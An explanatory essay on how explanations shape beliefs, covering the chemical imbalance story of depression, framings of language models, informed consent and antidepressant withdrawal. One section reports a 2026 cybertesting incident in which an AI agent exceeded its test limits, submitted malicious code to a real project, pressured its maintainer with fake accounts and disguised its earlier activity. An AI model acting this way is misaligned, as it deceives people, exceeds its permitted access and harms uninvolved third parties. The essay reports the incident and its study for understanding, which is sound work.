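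The students in the first group became more likely to attribute their depression to a chemical imbalance, but they blamed themselves just as much as the second group did. They were also more pessimistic about recovering and less confident that they could manage their bad moods. They expected medication to work better than psychotherapy, while the second group expected the two to work about equally well, according to Critical Psychiatry's *What's wrong with believing in the chemical imbalance theory of depression?* (2014). Bet On It calls the effects modest but suggests that a wholehearted belief could do many times as much harm. That is a guess, and the effect of a surprising test result might equally fade within a week.

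The experiment's comparison group had just received an all-clear about their brain chemistry, so some of the difference could come from their relief, or from the other students' disappointment at any bad result. Researchers have partly addressed this problem by giving people fake genetic results. *Genetic testing for susceptibility to major depressive disorder* reports that people told they carried a gene for depression remembered having more depressive symptoms than people told they carried one for high blood pressure. Both groups had received bad news, so bad news alone doesn't explain the difference.

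An older experiment by Danny Lam and Paul Salkovskis had a more neutral comparison. According to the British Psychological Society, 49 patients with anxiety or depression watched a video of a woman who had panic attacks. Beforehand, some read that psychological processes cause panic, some that a chemical imbalance does, and some that nobody knows the cause. *Problems and Prescriptions in Psychiatric Explanation* (Schwarz, 2025), a philosopher's review of this research, reports that the patients who read about a chemical imbalance thought recovery less likely than either of the other groups did. So the chemical explanation probably lowers hope, and the difference isn't only due to psychological explanations raising it. But the sample was small, and the patients were judging a stranger with a different problem.

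Brett Deacon had already studied the chemical imbalance explanation with Grayson Baird in 2009, in a paper subtitled "reducing blame at what cost?" Schwarz reports that the explanation reduced self-blame but weakened people's sense that they could recover from depression or manage it. Schwarz also lists the paper among those in which biological explanations made people favour medication over therapy. According to Schwarz, Kemp and colleagues found less self-blame too, but they contradict this in their abstract. The two experiments therefore found similar harms but differed on the explanation's main benefit, reduced self-blame.

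### Blame, danger, distance and recovery

Single experiments with students can mislead, so researchers have pooled them. *The 'side effects' of medicalization* (Kvaale, Haslam and Gottdiener, 2013) combined 28 experiments on all kinds of biological explanations, including genetic ones, for a range of mental disorders. Loughman and Haslam later combined the seven experiments that concerned the brain or its chemistry, including those by Kemp and by Deacon and Baird. A positive number in this table means people scored higher on the outcome after a biological explanation. The confidence intervals are for the seven brain experiments.

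| Outcome | All biological explanations (g) | Brain explanations only (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | −0.32 | −0.24 | −0.73 to 0.26 |
| Perceived dangerousness | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.47 |
| Desire for distance | no usual effect | 0.22 | 0.01 to 0.43 |
| Prognostic pessimism | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.06 to 0.59 |

All of these effects are fairly small. Brain explanations raised prognostic pessimism, the belief that a condition will last or is unlikely to improve, by 0.32 standard deviations. That is roughly the average advantage of antidepressants over placebo. The two figures measure different things, so we can't subtract one from the other, but an effect of this size is worth a doctor's attention.

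Biological explanations probably make people blame others a little less, although Loughman and Haslam conclude that brain explanations have no link with blame. The table doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because only four experiments measured blame and their confidence interval easily includes the reduction of 0.32 that Kvaale and colleagues found. Loughman and Haslam reply that they had more data on blame from surveys, which also showed no reduction, but the interval for the surveys is wide as well. It is more doubtful that a chemical explanation makes depressed people blame themselves less, given what happened with the sham test.

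The result for dangerousness is uncertain. Kvaale and colleagues warn that it could reflect publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish studies that find an effect. The experiments also covered disorders such as schizophrenia, which people already associate with violence. The result for distance, meaning reluctance to have someone as a neighbour or friend, comes from only three experiments. The result for pessimism has the best support because it appeared in both analyses, but the analyses are not independent, since the later one reused many studies from the earlier one.

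Kvaale's team also pooled 25 correlational studies, which measure existing beliefs and so can't show which belief came first. People who believed in biological causes blamed those affected less (r = −0.19), but saw them as slightly more dangerous (r = 0.09) and wanted slightly more distance from them (r = 0.05). In Loughman and Haslam's 19 studies of brain explanations, the correlations were 0.04 for blame, 0.14 for dangerousness and 0.10 for distance, and chance could explain all three. For depression alone, the correlation with distance was 0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people, so believing in a chemical imbalance barely predicts whether someone would mind having a depressed neighbour.

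None of those 19 studies measured pessimism, but later ones have. In a survey of 978 college students, *Comparing biogenetic with functional descriptions of depression* found that students who believed in biological causes had less hope of recovery, and that this belief was unrelated to blame. Florence (2020), in *Disproven Chemical Imbalance Theory Leads To Worse Depression Outcomes*, describes a study of 279 patients in an intensive treatment programme. Those who believed in a chemical imbalance expected to improve less and had more symptoms at the end. The headline's causal claim goes too far, because people whose depression has resisted every treatment have good reason both to suspect their brain chemistry and to expect little improvement.

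### Who the story helps

Some people may benefit from the chemical imbalance explanation even if patients on average do not. Family doctors have told interviewers that they use it to relieve guilt and to encourage patients to accept and have confidence in treatment. Some patients in *Recovery from recurrent depression with mindfulness-based cognitive therapy and antidepressants* regarded their medication as a "physiological need". Patients who think this way can take a daily pill without feeling that it proves they lack willpower.

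Some survey evidence also counts in the story's favour. In a 2020 study by Sarah Mann and Richard Contrada, which Psyciencia summarises, people who attributed depression to biology held less stigma towards it, especially if they had experience of depression. *Lifestyle causal beliefs are associated with higher personal and perceived stigma*, a survey of 5,000 German adults, found more stigma among people who thought an unhealthy way of living causes depression. Someone who gives up the chemical story might adopt that belief instead.

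Patients can also find relief in hearing that a chemical imbalance didn't cause their illness. A psychiatrist who commented on Critical Psychiatry's post wrote that patients are "almost universally grateful" to hear this. Perhaps they are mostly grateful to a doctor who takes the time to explain something.

There is little evidence on whether the chemical imbalance story gets people into treatment. *Influence of mental health literacy on help-seeking behaviour for mental health problems*, which followed young adults in Switzerland, found that those who believed in biological causes were less likely to be seeking help at the time but more likely to seek it later. The researchers speculate that fear of stigma held people back at first. Thibodeau and colleagues ran two large experiments, with 847 and 1,102 adults, in which people read about a student with symptoms of depression. About 97% said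 the student should seek help, so a chemical explanation could hardly have raised the figure. Labels and explanations mainly affected how responsible people thought the student was and which treatment they recommended. Their other attitudes depended more on personal experience of depression and on politics.

The chemical imbalance story may affect which treatment people choose more than whether they seek treatment. Dolan (2026) reports that people who believe it also tend to stay on antidepressants longer. Antidepressants work about as well as psychotherapy for most cases of depression, so preferring them isn't harmful in itself. It becomes harmful when someone turns down therapy that would have helped, or starts it expecting it to fail.

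### Why a chemical cause sounds permanent

The pessimism is odd, because the advertisements presented the imbalance as something a pill could correct. We would expect people to feel more hopeful about a problem with a known treatment than about sadness that nobody can explain.

Loughman and Haslam's explanation is psychological essentialism, the habit of thinking that members of a category share a hidden nature that makes them what they are. People think this way about animal species, so they believe a tiger painted to look like a lion is still a tiger. If they think about depression in the same way, they see low serotonin as part of what kind of person someone is rather than a passing state of the body. Recovery then seems unlikely, because they assume a person's nature doesn't change. Depressed people also seem more different from everyone else, because they are seen as a separate kind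 of person. But people may also blame them less, because nobody chooses their nature.

This account fits genes better than brain chemistry, which changes all the time. Loughman and Haslam suggest that the public may nevertheless picture a brain disorder as something like dementia, which drugs can ease but not cure. They also offer a rival explanation for the fear, which is that people may assume someone with a faulty brain can't control what they do. That would explain why people see such a person as dangerous even if they don't believe in a fixed inner nature.

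Schwarz doubts that essentialism explains enough, because clinicians show similar effects even though they know that mental illnesses have many causes and mostly reject essentialism when asked. In studies by Woo-kyoung Ahn and colleagues, clinicians were repeatedly reminded that biological, psychological and environmental causes can overlap, but they still tended to treat a strong biological basis as a reason to expect less from psychotherapy. In another study, clinicians felt less empathy for imaginary patients when they read a biological explanation of the symptoms.

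Schwarz proposes that people also infer from an explanation what kind of problem they have. A student who fails an exam that was entirely about one obscure book by Hegel could say "I failed because the exam was all about Hegel" or "I failed because I didn't study Hegel." Both describe the same events, but the first suggests complaining to the department and the second suggests going to the library. Likewise, "your serotonin is low" makes depression seem like a chemical problem and so suggests a chemical solution, even to a clinician who knows that talking can help too. This convincingly explains why people prefer drugs, but it explains the pessimism less well, since a chemical problem with a chemical solution needn't last.

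One set of experiments tried to separate the effects of essentialism from those of biological explanations. Researchers described invented mental illnesses to 517 adults as either fixed and all-or-nothing or changeable and fuzzy, without mentioning the brain or the body. The fixed descriptions made people expect more from drugs but did not affect stigma or their expectations of talk therapy. So essentialism can produce part of the preference for drugs without a biological explanation, but its role in stigma remains unproven.

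### Adding a message about change

If people lose hope because they think biology is fixed, teaching them that it changes should help. Lebowitz and Ahn (2015) tried this with people who had symptoms of depression. In *Emphasizing Malleability in the biology of depression*, they report that the lesson had lasting effects on pessimism and on people's sense that they could do something about their depression. This is encouraging for doctors, who wouldn't have to deny that the brain is involved to give patients hope. Hinshaw (2022), in *Psychological problems, biomedical models, and stigma*, similarly argues that medical accounts don't inherently stigmatise people as long as they leave room for other causes.

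In one of the fake gene tests, an educational video shown after the results didn't undo every effect of the test. People who believed they had the gene still remembered more symptoms, averaging 13.9 points on a standard depression questionnaire, compared with 11.1 for those who believed they didn't. This matters in a clinic because doctors diagnose depression largely from what patients remember.

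### Depression as a signal

A newer alternative describes depression as a signal that something in a person's life needs attention, much as pain draws attention to an injury. *Framing Depression As a Signal Promotes Positive Impacts on Offset Efficacy* (Schroder, Devendorf and Zikmund-Fisher, 2022) tested this message in a trial of 877 people against one describing depression as a disease with known risk factors. The signal message reduced stigma and made people more confident that they could overcome depression. But the participants had never had treatment, and PsyPost notes that the researchers measured only immediate effects. Psychiatry at the Margins' *The impact of framing depression as a functional signal* objects that patients in clinics, such as those whose depression has already ruined a career, may react differently.

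*Comparing biogenetic with functional descriptions of depression* compared a message describing depression as a signal with one describing it in biological terms, among 1,221 relatives of people with depression. The effects of the two messages did not differ significantly on 12 of the 17 outcomes the researchers had specified in advance. The biological message led to less blame, while the signal message led to more optimism about recovery.

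Elizabeth Kneeland and colleagues (2026) then separated the idea that depression has a biological cause from the idea that something in the brain is broken, which the chemical imbalance story combines. *New study shows the “chemical imbalance” theory of depression may hinder patient agency* (Petrova, 2026) describes their three experiments. In the second, 279 adults read about Alex, a fictional patient whose blood test showed low serotonin. Some read that this meant a chemical imbalance and a malfunctioning brain. Others read that serotonin is supposed to drop when a person's needs aren't met, so Alex's brain was working properly. The second group thought Alex had more control over the depression and rated it as less severe. The results were much the same in an experiment with 296 adults that instead used an overactive amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion.

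In the third experiment, 148 adults each read four versions of a case, with either a biological or an environmental cause, presented as either a malfunction or a signal. They were more hopeful about the signal versions regardless of the cause. This suggests that the word "imbalance" is more harmful than the word "serotonin". It also fits the lessons about changeable biology, which kept the biological explanation but removed the idea of a permanent fault.

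However, people who read the signal message held Alex more responsible for being depressed, so Kneeland's team advises doctors who use it to also discourage judgement. Participants also found the malfunction story slightly more believable, which the researchers attribute to decades of drug advertising.

These experiments measure how a message affects people, and a false message can have good effects. Nobody has shown that depression is generally a useful signal, and a blood test can't reveal how much serotonin is in Alex's brain. A doctor who told a real patient that their serotonin had dropped as a warning about their life would be replacing one unsupported claim with another.

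## How descriptions of language models change trust and the sense of danger

Psychologists measured the effects of the chemical imbalance story by giving it to some people and a different explanation to others. Researchers have begun to test descriptions of language models the same way, and the results so far are clearer on trust than on fear.

### Machine, tool or companion

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, ran two experiments with short videos. For the first, in November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 American adults who knew little about AI to watch one of three videos or none. Each video lasted under five minutes and had a different message, but all three shared a narrator, much of their opening and ending, and a passage on how models learn from huge amounts of text.

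The machine video explained next-token prediction: a model given the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the" might continue with "beach" or "mountains". The tool video listed uses, such as summarising text, and gave tips, such as asking about the top attractions in Paris rather than just Paris. The companion video compared talking to a language model to "talking to a close friend who truly cares about you" and showed the model as a robot, while the other two showed it as a labelled box.

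The researchers then measured mind attribution, the degree to which people credit a system with thoughts, feelings or intentions. Participants rated language models from 1 to 7 on 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired. Those who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers weren't just repeating what they had heard. Viewers of the companion video gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). Almost nobody thought a language model had bodily feelings, whichever video they had watched.

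People who watched the machine video credited language models with about as much of a mind as people who watched no video. Ratings for emotions were already near the bottom of the scale, but ratings for cognitive capacities had plenty of room to fall. Perhaps the cognitive ratings didn't fall because the narrator never claimed that a program that predicts words can't reason. Critics who call a model autocomplete usually add that claim, so their descriptions might have a larger effect.

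People who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48 out of 7). They were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70).

Trust in what the models write was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31), with the other two groups in between. Only the difference between those two videos was statistically reliable. The description that raised mind attribution produced the least trust, although many critics warn that human-like descriptions make people trust machines too much. The companion video's promise of friendship isn't an obvious reason to trust a chatbot's facts, and some viewers may have found it overblown. Chen and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

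People who had watched any video were also more confident in their ratings of the models' mental capacities (4.95, against 4.47 for those who had watched none). One video described the models as word predictors and another as caring friends, so better information can't explain all of the extra confidence.

### From belief to reliance

Chen and colleagues ran their second experiment in August 2025 with 604 people who used chatbots no more than twice a week. It used the same videos and added a quiz. Participants answered eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. With each question, they saw a response from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers made half of Theta's responses wrong and half self-contradictory, in every combination. One response stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica,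 then that the government has completely banned diving there, then that tour companies run dives. The researchers counted a final answer that matched Theta's as reliance.

The videos made no overall difference to how often people agreed with Theta, which was about 75% of the time in every group. People noticed contradictions, agreeing with 85% of the consistent responses and 62% of the contradictory ones. The gap was wider among those who watched the machine video, at 87% and 57%. Someone who ignored Theta and guessed would have matched it half the time, so these viewers gave its contradictory responses little weight.

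This is fairly good evidence that a short account of word prediction can make people more careful, at least for the next 15 minutes. That caution was unlikely to improve their scores, because Theta's contradictory responses were right as often as its consistent ones. Participants got about 45% of the questions right either way, which is worse than tossing a coin, probably because many of the correct answers were surprising. Outside the experiment, a chatbot that contradicts itself is probably more likely to be wrong, so the same caution would be more useful.

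False answers are harder to catch when they are fluent and consistent. Participants agreed with 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether any of the videos changed this, since they had chosen questions that few people could answer unaided. But the machine video could hardly have helped much, because knowing that a program predicts words doesn't show people which of its answers are false.

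Using Theta also weakened some of the videos' effects. Companion viewers who took the quiz before rating the models' cognitive capacities gave an average rating of 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who rated them first. Ratings in the tool group were also lower after the quiz, at 4.79 compared with 5.33. Theta was designed to be unreliable, so a good chatbot might have had the opposite effect. In both experiments, the researchers measured only the immediate effects of one video, whereas most people hear many descriptions of AI over months or years, some of them contradictory.

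### Human-like words and human-like behaviour

The companion video differed from the others in content as well as wording. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), by Inie, Druga and colleagues including Bender, tested wording more directly. The researchers invented 16 AI products in eight pairs, such as two drones or two shopping assistants, and wrote two short descriptions of each, one human-like and one plain. The human-like descriptions presented the product as something that thinks, acts or communicates, or borrowed terms from biology. Then 954 people chose between the products in these pairs, with one always described in human-like words and the other in plain ones.

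Asked which product they would trust for their own use, people chose the human-like description 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51%, which is close enough to half to be chance. But they preferred the human-like descriptions of personal assistants in both rounds of the study, which used different kinds of human-like wording. They also preferred the plain descriptions of drones, though only in the first round. Inie and colleagues made so many comparisons that a few would look significant by luck, so only the result for personal assistants deserves much weight.

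The participants' comments suggest why wording mattered so little. People were thinking about what could go wrong with each product, and many distrusted both and picked the less risky one. One wrote, "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people". Because every choice was between two different products, a large difference in stakes could easily have hidden a small effect of wording. The study shows that human-like words don't override judgements about risk, but it doesn't rule out an effect on someone who uses a single chatbot every day.

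Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied a chatbot's behavior without changing how it was described. Their 115 participants, whose average age was 21, had a series of short conversations with the chatbot on topics from biology to relationship advice. For about half of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more or less warm and more or less competent. Participants rated the warmest version 1.3 points more human than the coldest on a seven-point scale, while competence made no clear difference to that rating. Competence affected trust far more than warmth did, with the most competent version scoring 2.3 points higher than the least competent and the warmest 0.6 points higher than the coldest.

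The remaining participants saw versions of the chatbot that varied in empathy. Trust rose by about half a point when its replies expressed an understanding of the user's feelings. Replies that expressed the same feelings as the user made the chatbot seem more human but no more trustworthy.

So people can find a chatbot more human without trusting it more, which makes the companion video's results less puzzling. The results still conflict, because warmth raised trust a little in Kadambi's conversations, while the companion video, if anything, lowered it. Perhaps talking to a friendly chatbot affects trust differently from hearing a narrator promise one. Kadambi's participants also talked to several versions one after another, which makes differences between them easier to notice.

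Competent behaviour moved trust by 2.3 points, while the largest gap between any two of Chen's videos was less than half a point. The samples and questions differed, but the comparison suggests that people who use a chatbot will probably judge it mainly by how well it seems to work. This is a concern because the people who took Theta's quiz mostly couldn't tell when it was working.

### Showing people that answers vary

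Designers could also show users that a chatbot's answers are partly random. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, but users normally see only one answer. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed people ten answers at once, hoping this would make the model seem less like a person and help people trust it only as much as it deserved.

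Showing people ten answers from the model, a display intended to discourage undue trust, had no statistically significant effect on trust or on how human the model seemed. With only 19 participants, nearly all of them graduate students, the study could have detected only a very large effect. The interviews are more useful. One participant said the ten answers overlapped a lot, "which makes me feel like it's pretty reliable". Another took the differences between answers as a sign that the model knew a great deal. The display might therefore increase undue trust, whether the answers agree or not.

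Agreement between answers is some evidence that they are right, but it can mislead, as a puzzle from the study shows. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family and the other two are the youngest in theirs, so only Clarissa has an elder brother. Yet seven of GPT-4's ten answers in one display began by stating that Keira had one, and only two of those seven went on to reach the right name. Current models would find the puzzle easy, but any system with a systematic fault can give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

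These interviews don't fit easily with Chen's results. People who had watched a video about word prediction relied less on responses that contradicted themselves, while some people who saw ten answers interpreted the variation generously. A contradiction within one paragraph is perhaps harder to excuse than a disagreement between two answers. The difference may also just reflect who took part, since the second study had so few people.

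### "It only predicts words, so it can't be dangerous"

Neither Chen's team nor Inie's asked people about severe harm, so their results can't settle whether calling a model autocomplete makes people less afraid of it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports an experiment that comes closer. The researchers surveyed people's views on AI before and after they read material in either human-like or plain language, and gave another group articles about severe, large-scale risks. But plain language isn't the same as the autocomplete slogan, so a direct test would show some people the slogan alone and then ask how likely they thought a serious accident was.

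Whatever its effect on people, the argument is weak. It is that a model only predicts words, that predicting words isn't understanding, and that the model therefore can't do serious harm. This follows only if nothing can do serious harm without understanding. People rarely state that premise, and it is false as a general rule. Flu viruses kill people and computer worms have disrupted hospitals, though neither understands anything.

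A defender could narrow the premise to harms a virus can't cause, such as persuading a receptionist to let an intruder in or planning a burglary, which do seem to require some grasp of people and the world. But these harms don't require grasping meaning as people do, perhaps with conscious experience, since a convincing lie can mislead a reader whatever produced it. The understanding they need is the ability to do the job, such as working out what would satisfy a suspicious reviewer and writing it. Nothing about predicting words rules out that ability, and a model that picks its rhyme before writing the line is already doing more than the word "autocomplete" suggests.

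"Only words" is also a poor description of many current products. In an AI agent, a second program carries out commands the model writes, such as to run code or open a web page, and adds the results to the text for the model to continue from. How much damage a mistake can do depends heavily on what the agent can access, and we can't learn that from knowing that it produces tokens.

In 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues used the same description to argue that language models are dangerous, in a paper titled "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots." Anyone who calls a model a stochastic parrot to dismiss its risks reverses their argument. Their conclusion doesn't follow from the mechanism alone either, but they added the missing premise that people read meaning into fluent text. However, they worried mainly about what readers would believe, and an agent can cause harm even if nobody believes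 what it writes.

### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave AI agents a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In the most serious case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

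The attempt failed because a human reviewer refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but its *Incident Report*, published that August, states that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". Agents had gone beyond the test's limits in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

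Some of the circumstances were unusual. The exercise was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions implied that no permitted solution existed, although the behaviour also occurred in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or not to. The model is not publicly available in this configuration. UK AISI cautions that a few events under such specific conditions can't show how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

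Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that people use. The institute wrote that it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, and the reviewer who turned down the code didn't have to decide whether it did. The argument that a language model is safe because it only predicts words fails either way. If Mythos 5 didn't understand, its lack of understanding didn't stop it from making the attempt, and if it did, then a program that writes one token at a time can understand.

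In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation, so that nothing the model did could reach the internet. They took a summary of the original run from just before the malicious submission and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model carry on with its task or asked it directly about the situation.

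After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, made no attacks, possibly in part because its written reasoning more often mentioned that it might be under test.

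The models' written reasoning didn't help much either. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any reasoning about harm to real people. Mythos 5's explanations often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as part of the simulation. For instance, its reasoning treated the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant as proof that the maintainer was an AI, but many human programmers use such assistants.

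These replays are limited because a model might behave differently if its text contains signs of a simulation. The researchers left one newer model, GPT-6 Astra, out of this comparison because it identified the simulation too often. Still, the results undermine a second comforting idea, that a model able to recognise harm will avoid causing it. A tester who had only asked Mythos 5 about right and wrong would have got mostly good answers once the evidence was clear, but would have learned little about what it would do halfway through a long task.

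### From "it thinks" to trust or alarm

People who say that a chatbot thinks can go wrong in two opposite directions, and each depends on a premise of its own.

Believing that a chatbot thinks gives us reason to trust it only if we assume that whatever thinks is usually right or is on our side. Chen and colleagues found that people who credited language models with more cognitive capacity also tended to agree with Theta more often, while crediting the models with emotions made no clear difference. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, so the extra reliance was unwarranted. This is only a correlation, though, and people who like technology may both rate the models' cognition higher and agree with Theta more. As a rough check, the companion video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point in the first experiment but didn't detectably raise reliance in the second. Even if the correlation were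 entirely causal, a rise of that size would increase agreement by only one or two percentage points, which the experiment was too small to detect. So believing that a chatbot thinks may well increase reliance, but probably not by much on quiz questions.

The assumption that a chatbot is on our side may matter more in private life. Kadambi and colleagues warn that people may share more personal information with an AI they consider a friend, even though the information goes to a company. These people are mistaken about who receives what they share, and learning how accurate the model is wouldn't correct that mistake.

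Alarm requires a different assumption, that anything that thinks must want what people want, such as power, freedom or revenge. In the July incident, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone publicly challenged the malicious code. UK AISI attributes this to persistence at the task the testers had set, with deception as a by-product. Its account doesn't require a grudge or a wish to escape, and the agents didn't try to break out of their test environment or attack the institute's own systems. The incident still seems to fit the assumption, because a person who did the same would probably have a guilty conscience and something to gain.

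That explanation is little comfort to the maintainer, since an agent without malice would have done the same harm if it had succeeded, but it does affect what people should do about the problem. Someone looking for malice might feel safe with a polite model that gives good answers about ethics, as Mythos 5 often did. The institute instead took precautions that would be just as necessary if everyone agreed that the model was autocomplete: it restricted internet access, began to build monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and added checks that each exercise has a permitted solution.

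## Mechanism stories in informed consent

Informed consent is agreement that a person gives after learning the facts that matter to the decision. The British legal test for which facts matter comes from a court case about a birth that went wrong.

Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Diabetic mothers tend to have bigger babies, and in 9–10% of their vaginal deliveries the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her doctor didn't routinely mention this because she thought the risk of a grave problem for the baby was very small, and that women who knew about it would choose a caesarean. Complications during the delivery left Montgomery's son with serious disabilities.

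In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risks and of reasonable alternatives. It rejected the lower courts' test, which asked whether a responsible body of doctors would have accepted the doctor's silence as proper. As UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* explains, a risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person facing the same decision, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that it would matter to this particular patient. The judges added that percentages alone can't determine whether a risk is material, and that the doctor must talk with the patient. Doctors may withhold information for the patient's own good, but only as a narrow exception.

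This test covers risks and alternatives, and patients can usually weigh those without knowing how a treatment works. A patient can agree to take aspirin, for example, without hearing about prostaglandins. But sometimes the mechanism would change a person's choice. SSRIs act on serotonin, and too much serotonin is toxic, so the mechanism matters to a patient who already takes another drug that raises it. It can also matter for moral reasons. Someone who believes that life begins at fertilisation may want to know whether a contraceptive prevents fertilisation or acts afterwards, even if both types work equally well.

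Montgomery's doctor withheld information because she expected it to change women's decisions, which is good evidence that it was material. The same reasoning applies to the chemical imbalance story. Blease (2013), in *The duty to be Well-informed*, suggests that some doctors may emphasise an imbalance partly to encourage reluctant patients to take medication. If doctors use the story to influence that decision, its truth matters to informed consent.

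### Starting, continuing and stopping

In NPR's *When It Comes To Depression, Serotonin Isn't The Whole Story* (2012), the reporter Alix Spiegel recalls seeing a psychiatrist at 17, in the late 1980s. The psychiatrist told her she had too little serotonin and the problem was "biological, just like diabetes, but it's in your brain". Then she handed Spiegel's mother a prescription for Prozac. Spiegel doesn't mention any discussion of alternatives, but she was recalling the appointment more than twenty years later.

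Comparing depression to diabetes can mislead patients about treatment. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin injections for life because their bodies make little or no insulin. Talking can't replace the injections, and stopping them is dangerous. A patient who applies this to depression will expect to take antidepressants indefinitely and see little point in therapy. Yet most guidelines recommend 6 to 12 months of medication for a single episode of moderate to severe depression. *Explaining Depression in Clinical Settings*, a 2017 review, argues that health professionals should avoid both the diabetes comparison and the chemical imbalance explanation.

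Annie was at first very reluctant to stop her antidepressants because her doctor had told her that she had less serotonin than other people. According to *Recovery from recurrent depression with mindfulness-based cognitive therapy and antidepressants*, she began to reduce them after a mindfulness course taught her another way to understand depression. Then her mother died and her husband's health got worse, and she went back on the drugs on her doctor's advice. Another patient decided that a chemical imbalance must be the cause after all when mindfulness failed to prevent a relapse. So people sometimes adopt the chemical imbalance story to make sense of what has already happened to them.

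Surveys that link patients' beliefs to their drug use are hard to interpret. *Believing in a "chemical imbalance" might keep patients on antidepressants longer* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of 497 people at a British talking-therapy service who had taken antidepressants. Those who held biological beliefs about their condition or medication had taken the drugs for a median of 12 months, compared with 6 months for everyone else. About 58% of them had ever tried to stop, compared with 68% of the others. The two groups had similar symptom scores at the start of therapy, so the believers weren't more ill at that point. But they may have had more past episodes, which would be a good reason to stay on the drugs, or years of taking a daily pill may have convinced them that they had a deficiency.

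Some long-term antidepressant users had never heard that treatment could be temporary. In *Toolkit to prompt and support stopping antidepressants in general practice*, Moura Ferreira, McDonald and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 Australians who had taken antidepressants for an average of 16.5 years. As part of a trial, they had received brochures with the recommended length of treatment (6 to 12 months), a list of reasons for and against stopping, and a plan for reducing the dose gradually. One man said of the recommended length, "No doctor has ever told me that." Twenty of the 31 began to reduce their dose and eight stopped completely, while six of the twenty returned to their old dose or resumed the drug. For one woman, the list confirmed that she still needed her medication. People who agree to such an interview are probably more interested in stopping than most, but facts about duration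 and alternatives helped these patients decide whether to stop or continue.

Doctors can't avoid the problem by leaving the mechanism out. In *What helps and what hinders antidepressant discontinuation?*, patients whose doctors hadn't explained how the drugs work had made up their own explanations from experience, friends and the internet. One woman hoped to "balance the electricity in my brain".

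### What stopping can feel like

Stopping an antidepressant can cause dizziness, nausea, insomnia, anxiety and sensations like small electric shocks. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, and much of the disagreement is about what to count.

*Incidence of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* (Henssler et al., 2024), the most influential estimate, found that 31% of people had at least one symptom after stopping an antidepressant, as did 17% after stopping a placebo. In trials that compared the two directly, the difference was only 8 percentage points. About 3% of people who stopped an antidepressant had severe symptoms.

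Moncrieff, Hobday and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal*, objected that most of these studies had not assessed withdrawal systematically. Studies with definite or probable drug company funding supplied 96% of the participants, who had taken the drugs for less than six months on average. Moncrieff's team reanalysed the five studies that had assessed withdrawal systematically, which included 601 people, and got 55% (95% confidence interval 31% to 81%).

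Henssler and two co-authors replied in *Double counting, double standards* (2025) that the reanalysis ignored placebo results and relied mostly on the drugs with the highest rates of withdrawal. Asking about a long list of symptoms can also inflate the figure. In one study that used a checklist, 44% of people reported symptoms after stopping a placebo. Moncrieff's team conceded in *False reassurances based on inadequate data not helpful* that the lack of a placebo group may have raised their estimate. But four of their five studies lasted three months or less, so the estimate could also be too low for long-term users. They pointed to a study of people treated for an average of 11 months, in which 66% of those who stopped paroxetine (Paxil) had withdrawal within a week.

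Another review, of 29 randomised trials, counted symptoms. A week after stopping, patients had on average one more symptom on a 43-item checklist than people who had continued the drug or taken a placebo, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Antidepressant discontinuation does not cause severe symptoms in most people, study finds*. This average could mean that everyone gets one extra symptom or that a minority get many. In *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation?*, half of the patients who stopped had four or more symptoms, compared with 21% of the control group. The researchers took the difference, 29%, as the rate of withdrawal syndrome, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true rate could be from 8% to 72%.

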